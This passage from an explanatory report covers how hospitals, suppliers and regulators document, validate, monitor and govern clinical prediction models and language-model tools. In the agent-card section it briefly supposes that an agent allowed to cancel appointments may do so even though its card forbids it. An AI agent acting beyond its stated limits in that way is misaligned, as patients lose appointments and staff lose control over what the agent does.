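Whether those checks are worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. One way to include this is net benefit, which counts true alerts and subtracts false ones after scaling them by how much harm they do. Suppose the staff at the two imaginary hospitals would accept nine needless checks to find one case. Each false alert then cancels one-ninth of a true one:

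- Outcome in 5% of patients: 400 − (1,425 ÷ 9) = 242
- Outcome in 1% of patients: 80 − (1,485 ÷ 9) = −85

The first hospital gains as much as if it had found 242 cases with no false alerts. The second would do better with no alerts, although the model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. If a false alert led to a risky procedure instead of a quick check, staff might accept only two for each case found, and the first hospital would also do better with no alerts (400 − 1,425 ÷ 2 is about −313).

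Decision curve analysis repeats this calculation for a range of exchange rates and plots the results. For version 2 at Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only where false alerts do little harm. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* (2026) notes that developers of models for appendicitis rarely report this analysis. A supplier can draw the curve from its test data, but it cannot choose the exchange rate, which depends on what a hospital's staff will do after an alert and what else they would have done with the time.

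## What should documentation say about risk, and how is it kept true?

A risk entry describes how one kind of error could hurt someone. A hospital can use a mortality model's sensitivity of 61% to work out how many dying patients the model will miss, but not what will happen to them as a result. A miss does no harm if doctors give the same care they would have given without the model, but a patient may die if they put off a visit because the score was low.

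### The parts of a risk entry

The international standard ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, gives makers of medical devices a method for managing risk. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for evaluating diagnostic AI, recommends the same method for models, because a false negative can delay treatment and a false positive can lead to an unnecessary procedure.

Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* sets out the narrow meanings that the standard gives everyday words. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes somebody to it. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has taken measures against it. A complete entry therefore gives the hazard, the events that lead from it to harm, the people harmed, the severity and likelihood, the measure taken and the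 residual risk.

Teams easily disagree about which event is the hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, gives the example of a software bug that displays the wrong medication, which then harms a patient. The bug, the display and the medication are all potential sources of harm. One remedy is to treat only the last step before the hazardous situation as the hazard, here the wrong medication, and to list the others as causes. Without a rule like this, a team may record the same fault as a hazard in one entry and a cause in another.

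Many makers plot the severity of each risk against its likelihood on a grid, with labels such as "minor" and "fatal" along one side and "improbable" and "frequent" along the other. Van Vroonhoven warns that the grid cannot replace criteria for acceptable risk, which the maker has to set beforehand. The labels also need numbers, because a failure in one score out of 10,000 may sound remote even though it would happen three or four times a year at a hospital that scores 100 new patients a day.

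### A worked entry for a mortality model

At the planning stage, someone suggested using the Duke mortality model to allocate intensive-care beds. Under ISO 14971, that would be reasonably foreseeable misuse, a use that the maker did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A doctor with too many patients might also use low scores to decide who can wait.

A team can estimate how often a low score could lead to a death. With the threshold at 0.04, the Duke figures imply that a hospital admitting 100 patients a day would have about 340 deaths a year among patients without an alert. The model would contribute to only some of these. Suppose staff delay care because of the low score in one case out of 50, and the delay is fatal in a quarter of those cases. The estimate is then 340 ÷ 50 ÷ 4, or 1.7 deaths a year. Both fractions are invented, and a real team would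 need incident reports or observation on the wards to estimate them. Stating them separately lets a reviewer challenge either one.

| Part of the entry | Mortality model |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A low score for a patient who is in danger |
| Events leading to harm | The patient gets worse after the daily score. A doctor deciding whom to see first takes the low score as reassurance, and treatment starts late. |
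| Who is harmed | Patients who deteriorate quickly; patients whose group did well in the training data only because hospitals treated them promptly |
| Severity | Fatal |
| Likelihood before the measure | 1.7 deaths a year |
| Measure | The software shows alerts only and hides every score below the threshold. Staff continue their usual checks on all patients. |
| Likelihood after the measure | One death in about six years, if delays fall from one case in 50 to one in 500 |
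| Risk that remains | Staff may find the absence of an alert reassuring. The estimate also leaves out patients who survive a delay in worse health. |
| Check on the measure | Compare how quickly doctors reach deteriorating patients who have no alert, before and after the model's introduction |

Hiding the scores is a stronger measure than printing a warning, because a warning can only influence the people who read it. But the fall to one case in 500 is a guess until somebody does the check in the last row.

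Writing such an entry takes several kinds of knowledge. A data scientist may know how often scores are too low without knowing that doctors use them to plan their rounds. The final draft of ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), which applies ISO 14971 to machine learning, recommends a team that understands model development, computer systems, software testing, usability and clinical work. It also lists residual risks among the information that people outside the team may need, which is close to what the regulatory reader of the fraud FactSheet asked for.

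### Over-reliance, poor conditions and rules for stopping

The ISO document was published in June 2026, and NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls its 15-row table of hazards the most useful part. The table includes overtrust, and Lohachab and colleagues' example card for lung disease also names over-reliance as a risk. A ward manager needs to know how over-reliance would show itself, so naming the risk isn't enough. One way to find out is to ask clinicians for their decisions on a sample of patients before they see the score, then count how often they change a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing it.

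Documentation should describe when a model performs poorly in terms that a user can recognise at the time. "May be less accurate in complex patients" is too vague. A more useful warning is "Do not rely on a score from the first hour unless a blood count is available", which paraphrases Epic's advice on its second sepsis model. The entry should also state what the user should do instead.

A rule for stopping use needs a measure, a limit, a period, a person with the authority to switch the model off, and a plan for the work it was doing. For the Duke model, a hospital might write:

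> If fewer than 7% of alerts are correct for two months in a row, the medical director switches the alerts off, and ward doctors choose which patients to approach about goals of care.

The two-month condition makes stops due to chance rare. A hospital admitting 100 patients a day would receive about 340 alerts a month. If 8.5% of alerts were correct on average, as in the silent run, the monthly share would fall below 7% by chance about one month in seven, but two such months in a row would occur by chance only about once every four years. A smaller hospital would need a longer period because its monthly figures would vary more.

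### Why a correct document goes out of date

Documentation can become wrong after it is written, most obviously when the model is retrained and the old results describe a version no longer in use. ISO distinguishes planned retraining on collected data from continuous learning, in which the model adjusts with each new patient. Results for a continuously learning model soon go out of date, so its documentation also has to state the limits within which the model may change.

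Updates to other software can matter as much as updates to the model. If the laboratory renames a blood test, the model may stop receiving the result and treat it as missing.

Drift is a change in a model's performance as patients, practice or data recording change. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) lists coding systems and clinical note templates among the things that change over time. The Duke model's alerts became less reliable because fewer patients died.

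Monitoring becomes harder once a model affects care. Suppose 12% of a model's alerts are for patients who would die without extra treatment, and the alerts lead staff to save a third of them. Only 8% of alerts will then precede a death, so the model will appear to have got worse because its alerts prevented deaths. The monitoring record therefore needs to include what staff did after each alert.

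### What to record about a change

According to NSF, the ISO document expects makers to plan for change wherever monitoring after release matters to safety. The plan should cover what will trigger retraining, when to return to an earlier version and how often to check for drift. It should also give separate versions for the device, the model, the training data and the test data. A hospital could keep a shorter record, such as this invented one:

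| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Model 2.3, in use from 1 March 2026; replaces 2.2 |
| Reason for change | Too many false alerts after the death rate fell |
| What changed | Retrained on admissions from 2024 and 2025; new alert threshold |
| Fresh results | 9,000 later admissions with 150 deaths: sensitivity 62%, correct alerts 11% |
| Monitoring measures | Correct alerts each month; sensitivity and calibration each quarter |
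| Trigger for action | Correct alerts below 7% for two months in a row |
| Person responsible | Medical director, with a named deputy |

The sensitivity check requires someone to look for deaths among patients who had no alert. The results for version 2.2 should stay in the record so that readers can see whether version 2.3 is better.

A trigger also has to be precise. The lung disease card, whose values are illustrative, calls for a quarterly review, and for a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or prevalence shifts by more than 10%. In the Duke data, the AUC stayed far above 0.72 while the death rate fell from 3.0% to 1.6%. That fall of nearly half would trigger a new validation if "10%" means a relative change, but not if it means ten percentage points, because the rate fell by only 1.4 points.

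### Agreeing changes in advance

A US device maker must generally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it describes future changes in its application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

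1. The description of modifications lists each change, whether people or software will make it, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at certain sites.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and tell users.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

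The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the new edition describes the same three elements. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the new edition also uses a flowchart and example scenarios to show when a change still needs a new application.

One hypothetical example in the 2024 edition is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is two percentage points.

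The maker collects new data, retrains the model and tests it on patients whose data the developers could not use. If the model passes, the maker updates the labelling, informs users and records the change. If it fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the update, but may test again if the cause was unrelated to the plan.

If the new version also catches 90% of unstable patients, the test needs about 860 unstable patients to pass, which is when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval reaches 88% (treating the original 90% as exact). The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. If the maker compared it only with the previous one, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five updates that each lost two points and passed.

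In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new application to advertise this improvement, because the plan covered only detection and included no tests of prediction.

The FDA recommends that labelling describe the changes made so far, current performance and how users will learn of updates, for example through a version history. The labelling should leave out changes not yet in the user's version, since a hospital running an older version could otherwise rely on the wrong figures. Makers should also consider whether users can read the new labelling before installing an update, and when to return devices to an earlier version.

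The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law if it sells the device. Such plans are available only for software that the FDA regulates as a device, so a hospital may have to negotiate similar terms for its other models.

### Version history in SMART

A version history is useful only if readers can trust it. A supplier that controls its own database could change an AUC of 0.78 to 0.87 and delete the evidence. SMART, the framework for which Lohachab and colleagues wrote the lung disease card, makes such changes detectable.

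The framework has three main roles. A developer writes the card, a reviewer approves it, rejects it or asks for revisions, and a publisher releases it and can later withdraw it. The software stops an account from acting outside its role, but this achieves little if one person controls all three accounts. A card can go through up to ten rounds of revision. Nobody can reactivate a rejected or withdrawn card.

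A major change, such as a new algorithm or new validation data, requires a new card linked to the old one. Lohachab and colleagues demonstrated this by withdrawing version 1.0.0 of the lung disease card and publishing version 2.0.0 as its successor. Their system requires the old card to be withdrawn first, so while reviewers consider the new card, a hospital still using the old model will find only a withdrawn card for it.

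SMART computes a hash of each card so that changes can be detected. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single digit in the card produces a different hash. SMART stores the hash on a blockchain, a shared ledger where people can add entries but cannot alter past ones. A hospital can download a card, compute its hash and compare it with the one on the ledger. Because the card is stored elsewhere, the hospital cannot use the ledger to recover a lost file.

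Lohachab and colleagues ran 748 successful transactions on a public test network, and each account carried out only the actions its role allowed. They also tried five attacks using administrator powers. The system blocked four, but in the fifth the attacker gave an account a new role and successfully used it to forge an action. The forgery left a public trace that an outsider could find.

A matching hash proves that the file is the same as the one registered at that step, but not that its contents are true. If the developer had entered a false AUC on the first day, the hash would still match. Lohachab and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently vouches for the results a card lists as validated. They hope to link these results to the data and analysis scripts so that reviewers can recalculate them, which would do more to catch a false figure than the blockchain does.

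SMART was tested on example cards, not on documentation for models in clinical use. Its blockchain is most useful when different organisations write, store and rely on the records. A hospital that keeps records only for its own staff could get much of the benefit from an ordinary log that the people who write the documentation cannot edit.

### What language models and agents add

A discharge summary drafted by a language model may contain an invented diagnosis or omit a drug allergy. A table of true and false alerts doesn't capture such errors. The 2026 ISO document offers no guidance on them because it excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF points out that the boundary is unclear, since some devices use a language model only to choose from a fixed set of answers. Makers of these devices will have to decide whether the exclusion applies to them and justify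 the decision.

Imanov and colleagues propose a card for clinical language models that includes an audit of invented statements, omissions and unsafe summaries. It also covers the user's role, the supervision required, what should trigger an update and how to return to an earlier version. They demonstrated the card on a small model that finds identifying details and assigns diagnosis codes, using 498,000 synthetic clinical notes. Neither task involves writing text, so the demonstration could not test the audit of invented statements.

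Documentation should also include the prompt, which is the instructions that the software sends to the model with each request. A hospital that changes "summarise the admission" to "summarise the admission in three sentences" may get more omissions from the same model. The prompt therefore needs its own version number, and staff should repeat the tests when they change it.

An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a series of steps, such as searching records and booking appointments. Li and Tao (2026), in *AGENT-O*, propose an agent card that covers what the agent can see and do and when a person must step in. For an imaginary agent that arranges follow-up at a lung clinic, some of the entries might be:

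| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What can it read? | Clinic records and the appointment diary |
| Which tools can it use? | Record search and the booking system |
| What may it do alone? | Offer an earlier appointment |
| What needs approval? | Cancelling or delaying an appointment |
| When must it alert a person? | A patient reports worsening breathlessness |
| What happens if it fails? | A booking clerk receives the unfinished cases |

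The card does not enforce these limits. If the agent's account has permission to cancel appointments, it may cancel one even if the card lists this as prohibited, so someone has to compare the card with the account's permissions.

Li and Tao also used a language model to grade 279 papers on health-care agents and related work. The model rated the reporting of governance and safety as incomplete in 83% of them, compared with 26% for evaluation. These figures are rough because the grades were not checked by multiple human reviewers, and they concern research papers rather than the documentation that buyers receive.

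Hospitals often access a language model over the internet, and its supplier may replace it without any change to the hospital's own software. Li and Tao's card separates the model's role in the system, its versioned specification and its deployment, meaning the copy that ran. The deployment record can include the provider, version, settings and time of access, so if the supplier changes the model, the hospital can work out which summaries came from the new version. To detect unannounced changes, the hospital can run the same test notes through the tool every week and look for new errors.

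## What do a hospital's own reviewers ask before a model is used?

A model's version history at a hospital begins on the day it goes live, and before that somebody has to decide whether it should. Take an imaginary hospital that sends home 50 patients a day. Its discharge team wants to buy a model that predicts who will be readmitted within 30 days, so that nurses can phone the patients at highest risk. A review along the lines of those at Duke and Stanford would need roughly these documents:

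| Step | Document | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Registration form; diagram of who will do what with the score | Review office |
| Supplier's answers | Completed questionnaire or model card | Data scientists; security, finance and legal staff |
| Clinical and financial review | Estimate of benefit and cost | Clinicians, managers |
| Legal and equity review | Regulatory status; pictures of the screens; notes of interviews | Lawyers, ethicists |
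| Local validation | Results of a silent run | Data scientists, the clinician in charge |
| Approval | Summary with a recommendation; monitoring plan; fact sheet | Senior committee; clinicians for the fact sheet |
| Re-review | Monitoring report; list of changes | Senior committee |

The steps overlap in practice, and some hospitals are far less organised. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reports interviews with 55 people in Europe, who often described procurement as opaque even when they took part in it. Some hospitals had kept clinicians out of the early stages to save their time, then found that the product did not suit everyday work.

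### The request

Duke requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care with its Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) oversight programme. According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, this includes formulas that clinicians agreed on as well as models trained on data. Because the rule is so broad, staff and reviewers don't have to debate whether a simple score counts as AI.

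At Stanford, people who want a model meet the health system's data science team. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment that follows, called FURM for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". The team asks what problem the model would solve, how staff would use its output, and how it might affect patients, employees and the health system. It also looks for alternatives and draws a diagram of each point where a score would lead to an action. At the imaginary hospital, the diagram might show that nurses already phone every patient over 80, so the model could help only younger patients.

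### The supplier's answers

The Health AI Partnership, a network of health organisations coordinated from Duke, has published a list of what hospitals should ask suppliers. Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework* sets out its five domains. The questions in the last column are examples for the readmission model:

| Domain | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
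| Capabilities and intended use | What the system does, and whom it affects | Does it work for patients discharged to nursing homes? |
| Performance and compliance | Results, possible biases, risks, regulatory standing | How many readmissions does it miss? |
| Data stewardship | Security, data quality, retention, other uses of the data | Will the supplier train new products on our patients' records? |
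| Integration | Technical needs, staff, timetable, total cost | Which of our systems must supply data each morning? |
| Lifecycle management | Who supports, monitors and maintains the system | Who tells us when the model changes? |

Only the first two domains overlap much with a model card. Mark Sendak, who proposed the Model Facts label in 2020 and helped to develop this list, now argues that a label gives frontline clinicians a good summary but is not enough for deciding whether to buy a model. Hospitals in the partnership had been writing their own assessments because suppliers' information fell short. Sendak has a commercial interest, because he heads a company that aims to run a marketplace of proven health AI products. His argument is still convincing, because a buyer needs information about costs and data retention that a nurse responding to a high score does not.

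Other questionnaires go further into security. One from CHCANYS, New York State's association of community health centres, asks for a "bill of materials" covering the model's components, its sources of training data and any other companies' products it depends on. The last item matters when a supplier has built its tool on another firm's language model, because the hospital has no contract with that firm. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) includes sample contract language and 15 pages of questions for suppliers.

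### The Applied Model Card

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry-led partnership of health systems, companies and other groups, wants suppliers to answer the common questions in one standard format. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, compares its card to a nutrition label. Becker's Hospital Review's *The organization rolling out AI ‘nutrition labels’ for healthcare* lists the contents that CHAI planned. The right-hand column adds what the imaginary hospital would still have to find out:

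| Field | What a reviewer can learn | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who is responsible for the model | Whether another company supplies part of it |
| Intended uses | The decisions for which the supplier offers it | Whether phoning patients is one of them |
| Target patients | The people to whom it applies | How many of the hospital's own patients fit |
| Performance measures | How well it did in the supplier's tests | How well it does here, at the threshold the nurses can manage |
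| Security accreditations | Which outside security checks the supplier has passed | Whether the planned connection to the hospital's records is safe |
| Risks and ethical considerations | Failures and biases the supplier knows about | Whether the hospital's procedures prevent the harm |

Security accreditations are the clearest addition to the 2018 model card, and they suit a card that Anderson intended for procurement. A completed card would cover much of the first two domains in the Health AI Partnership's list but little of the last two.

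There is little evidence that hospitals use the card. The page for CHAI's *Applied Model Card* links to draft versions and announces a public registry, whose backers include Duke Health, Cleveland Clinic and several suppliers. Orr-Ewing (2025), the organisation's director of strategy and policy, counted more than 200 health systems among CHAI's members. But a health system can join CHAI or back a registry without asking a supplier for a card, and nobody appears to have published a count of completed cards or of hospitals that require them.

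### Would the model do any good here?

A supplier's performance figures cannot answer this question, because the benefit depends on what the hospital's staff have time to do. Suppose the readmission model flags ten of the 50 patients who go home each day, and three of those ten would come back without a call. If a call prevents one readmission in ten, phoning all the flagged patients would prevent about 110 readmissions a year. But if the nurses have time for only six calls a day and choose among the ten at random, they will prevent about 66. (Calling the patients with the highest scores first should do somewhat better.)

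Stanford's team uses simulation software to estimate the effect of such limits, then works out the cost. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating a single model into a workflow costs over $200,000. If the nurses' time costs the imaginary hospital another $200,000 a year, it will spend about $6,000 per readmission prevented in the first year, not including the supplier's charges.

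By March 2024, Stanford had put six proposals through this first stage:

| Proposal | Patients a year | Could it pay for itself? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find peripheral arterial disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs) | 1,400 | Yes | Advanced |
| Improve documentation and billing codes for inpatients | 35,000 | Yes | Advanced |
| Estimate calcium in the heart's arteries from CT scans | 5,800 | Yes | Not advanced at that point |
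| Prevent emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | No | Not advanced; new nurses would cost too much for so few patients |
| Find a serious type of heart attack in the emergency department | 150 | No | Not advanced; too few patients |
| Identify sepsis acquired in hospital | 2,700 | No | Not advanced; missed cases would cost too much relative to the benefit of correct alerts |

Four of the six proposals did not advance. Callahan and colleagues explain three of those decisions, and cost was central to all three. The reviewers needed information that a model card would not have supplied, such as how many extra nurses the hospital would need. The paper also states that a proposal can go ahead without paying for itself, but the two that went ahead were both expected to do so. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a committee that weighs finances this heavily could favour a billing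 tool over one that helps a small number of very sick patients. Its report should therefore give the expected health benefit separately from the financial effects.

Another health system turned down far fewer proposals. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. The two groups of reviewers may have seen proposals of different quality, so the different rates do not show which group was stricter. Neither account shows whether the reviews led to better outcomes for patients.

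### Legal and equity review

Duke's lawyers and regulatory staff may need to see more than a supplier's statement of compliance. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft list of evidence for a fast-track review, includes training materials, pictures of the interface, and a record of any change to the inputs, the interface, the recommended threshold or the decision the tool supports. Each of these changes could affect which regulations apply. For example, the hospital might buy the readmission model to decide which patients to phone and later use it to decide who is fit to go home, which would raise different legal questions and change the possible harm even though the software was the same.

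Stanford's ethics reviewers interview developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes managers and IT staff. They ask who will take responsibility for the model's performance, whether a person can switch it off, and what patients should be told about it. They also check whether the planned use might disadvantage any groups. For instance, the model for cancer patients was trained on data from people who came to the emergency department, so it might have directed help to patients who readily seek care and missed others who were just as ill.

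The readmission model could have the same fault. A patient who cannot afford to return, or who goes to another hospital, may look like a success in the training data. The model would then give similar patients low scores, and nurses would not phone them. Testing it on the same kind of data would not expose this, since the test would also count these patients as successes. Reviewers would need to ask how the supplier found readmissions to other hospitals and how it handled patients who never came back.

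Stanford also found a mismatch between one aim of the model for arterial disease and the patients it would screen. The model was meant to miss fewer cases among patients who were not white men, but the data suggested that most patients screened would be white. This did not stop the proposal. Callahan and colleagues describe ethical concerns as acceptable where the health system can monitor them or change the workflow to address them.

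### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Local validation normally starts with a test on past records, followed by a silent run, in which staff do not act on the model's scores. Under Stanford's plan for a silent run, reviewers check that the model receives its inputs correctly, that the data and scores resemble those in the earlier test, and that neither changes during the run. Next comes a "loud" run, in which staff act on the scores, sometimes with patients assigned at random to have the model used or not. Reviewers can learn whether the phone calls prevent readmissions only from the loud run.

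The imaginary hospital should allow more time than the supplier may suggest. It would discharge 1,500 patients in a month, but would need another 30 days to learn whether the last of them were readmitted. If 15% were readmitted, the run would include 225 readmissions. A sensitivity of 40% would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 46%, which is precise enough for a first decision.

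It is not good enough for an equity review, because a group with a tenth of the readmissions would have only 22 or 23, and the interval would run from about 20% to 60%. After a year, the group would have 270 readmissions and the interval would narrow to between 34% and 46%. The committee could approve the model on the overall result and require the group's results 12 months later, as long as the monitoring plan includes the date.

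Duke's draft list also includes clinical validation on a small, representative set of patients, for example by reading their records. This can catch errors that a table of results would not show, such as the software counting a planned return for chemotherapy as a readmission. The list includes validation in Duke's own test environment even for algorithms that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared.

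### Approval and re-review

The people who approve a model rarely have time to read everything. At Stanford, an executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly to consider the reports, each with a recommendation and the reasons for it. If the committee says no, the data science team tells the applicants what changes might lead it to say yes. According to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, the co-chairs at Duke are a vice dean for data science and a chief quality officer, and the members include the chairs of its groups on regulation and evaluation.

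Duke's draft list gives a good idea of what such a committee might read just before a model goes live:

- a short summary of the model's value, safety, usability, fairness and regulatory standing
- the possible effects of false alerts, missed cases and invented output
- results on new patients, collected as they arrived
- an account of data quality and missing data
- a monitoring plan, with reasons for the chosen measures and criteria for updating or withdrawing the tool
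- a fact sheet, with instructions for finding it

These are examples of "potential supportive evidence" rather than fixed requirements. The shorter list for a later review includes a report on performance, clinical effects and how much staff use the tool, along with any changes that might affect its legal status. It does not include a revised fact sheet, so the nurses could still be reading last year's figures after the committee had seen new ones. Adding a revised fact sheet to the later list would fix this.

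Duke was managing 52 models under this programme when Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) described it in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*. That figure counts all the models in Duke's portfolio, so it is not directly comparable with the six in Stanford's account, which are completed assessments of new proposals.

### Who keeps the documents together?

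By the time the readmission model is in use, its records could be spread across a purchasing file, a data scientist's folder and several people's email. Mayo Clinic has designed a system to prevent this. *AImedReport* (Brereton, Malik and colleagues, 2024) merges the items from six guidelines, including the 2018 model card and TRIPOD, into one list. It sorts them into five phases (prepare, develop, validate, deploy and maintain) and identifies the staff who should write, update or use each item.

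The work followed a review by Brereton (2023), *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science*, which found guidance scattered across many sources, with no agreed best practice. Combining the guidelines lets a team record a fact once and reuse it. For example, a data scientist might enter the ages and ethnic groups of the patients in the training data, and an ethicist could later use the entry to look for bias.

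For a purchased model, the supplier would have to provide most of the entries for the first two phases. Mayo's plan lists regulatory and legal staff only in the first phase, which seems too early for them to stop, since Duke expects later changes to affect a tool's legal status. AImedReport was a prototype in a spreadsheet in 2024, and Brereton and colleagues did not report how many models had gone through it or whether it saved any work.

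### How many hospitals test their models?

Duke, Stanford and Mayo are rich academic centres. National figures come from an annual survey of US hospitals, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, 82% had tested at least a few of them for accuracy on local data, and 74% had tested at least a few for bias. Fewer had tested all or most of their models:

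| Hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| More than 400 beds | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |

(Chang and colleagues do not label the measure behind the rows for each type of hospital, but the numbers are too low to fit the 82% and 74%.)

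A hospital's size made less difference than whether it belonged to a larger organisation. The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and members of a system grew from 22 percentage points to 35 in one year. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, which covered tests on data from the hospital "or health system". A small hospital in a large group could therefore answer yes because another hospital in the group had done the test, even if the two hospitals' patients were quite different.

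Healthcare Dive reports a separate study of US hospitals in which 61% had tested models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done so. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local testing was more common where hospitals built their own models, which the researchers attributed to building and testing requiring similar skills. The share of hospitals that had tested at least a few models for accuracy barely changed between 2023 and 2024, from 80% to 82%, so the gap between the separate study's 61% and the 82% for 2024 is not evidence of a sharp rise in testing.

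The survey relied on one well-informed person at each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and did not examine the tests themselves. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. Hardly any said their hospital had tested none of its models. Since 74% of hospitals held more than one person or group accountable for evaluation, some respondents may not have known what their colleagues had done.

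Staff time probably explains much of the gap. Stanford's data science team could complete about one stage of one assessment a month. According to Richwine and colleagues, hospitals with any AI reported an average of nine uses for it in 2025. At Stanford's rate, assessing nine tools in all three stages would take 27 months. Shorter reviews for low-risk tools could reduce the work. When Stanford considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team examined only the ethical questions before a pilot because it judged estimates of usefulness and cost unnecessary.

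### What suppliers can reasonably refuse

Some of the information reviewers want is commercially valuable. A competitor could learn from a full account of a model's design, or from the sources of its training data. IBM's researchers therefore left proprietary fields out of the fraud template they published, and the radiotherapy card makes some facts about architecture optional because suppliers objected.

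A trade secret is a much weaker reason to withhold results. Without seeing the model's code, the hospital can count how many readmissions it misses, just as outside researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model. Whether the supplier should disclose the list of inputs is harder to decide, because the supplier may regard it as part of the design, but reviewers need it to notice problems such as the Epic model's use of antibiotic orders.

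A supplier can settle many of these disputes by showing the inputs and the details of the training data to a few named reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. The agreement should leave the hospital free to warn its staff about a failure and to share its own test results with other hospitals. Otherwise each hospital would have to find the same fault itself.

Suppliers also have to answer many versions of the same questions. In an article on CHAI's new playbooks for reviewing AI, HIT Consultant (2026) complains that hospital committees have had to design their own uncalibrated processes. There seems to be no published estimate of the cost to suppliers, but it could be large. If 200 hospitals each sent a supplier a questionnaire that took 20 hours to complete, answering them would take about two full-time employees a year. This would be a greater burden for a start-up than for a large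 company. Hospitals can reduce the work by accepting a standard card for the common facts and adding only the questions that depend on their own plans.

No supplier can tell the imaginary hospital how many calls its nurses can make, how its clerks record planned returns or how well the model will predict for its patients. If a questionnaire demands these answers, the supplier will guess. The hospital has to find them out itself, though it will need the supplier's help to test the model.

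A contract can secure that help. The sample language from the Health Sector Coordinating Council gives hospitals a starting point, and ASHE, an association for hospital engineers and facility managers, reports that the guide also covers auditing, dependence on other companies and monitoring after deployment. For the readmission model, the terms might be:

| Term | What the supplier would agree to |
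|---|---|
| Trial | A three-month silent run before the hospital commits to buy |
| Records | A copy of every score, so that the hospital can check results itself |
| Changes | Sixty days' notice of a new version, with fresh test results |
| Faults | A warning within two working days of learning about a serious error at any customer |
| Exit | No penalty if the model falls below an agreed sensitivity |

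Terms like these turn a questionnaire's answers into promises the hospital can enforce. A large health system can refuse to sign without them. A small independent hospital whose record software comes with a model has far less bargaining power, and is also the kind least likely to test the model. A federal disclosure rule was one attempt to help such buyers. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector was still asking the US Department of Health and Human Services for help evaluating AI tools in June 2026.

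## What do device regulators and accreditors ask to see?

A regulator can keep a product off the market until the maker answers its questions, which gives it bargaining power that a small hospital lacks. Most of the answers never reach the hospital, because they go into a largely confidential technical file that the maker prepares for the regulator. Users receive the labelling, a legal term for the instructions and any other written or graphic material that comes with a device.

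### Which clinical software counts as a device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The UK's regulator takes a similar approach, according to Alattal and colleagues. But the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

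1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software when deciding about a patient.

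Software that interprets an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, fails the first condition even if the software is simple. A model that uses only hospital records can meet that condition, so the outcome may depend on the fourth, which is whether a doctor can check the basis for a recommendation. A doctor can compare a recommendation with the published guideline behind it, but can't easily retrace a score that adds up hundreds of decision trees.

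Documentation can therefore affect whether the FDA reviews a product. A supplier that explains its product's inputs, logic and evidence has a better claim to the exemption. If the product is exempt, the hospital gets a clearer explanation, but no regulator has checked it.

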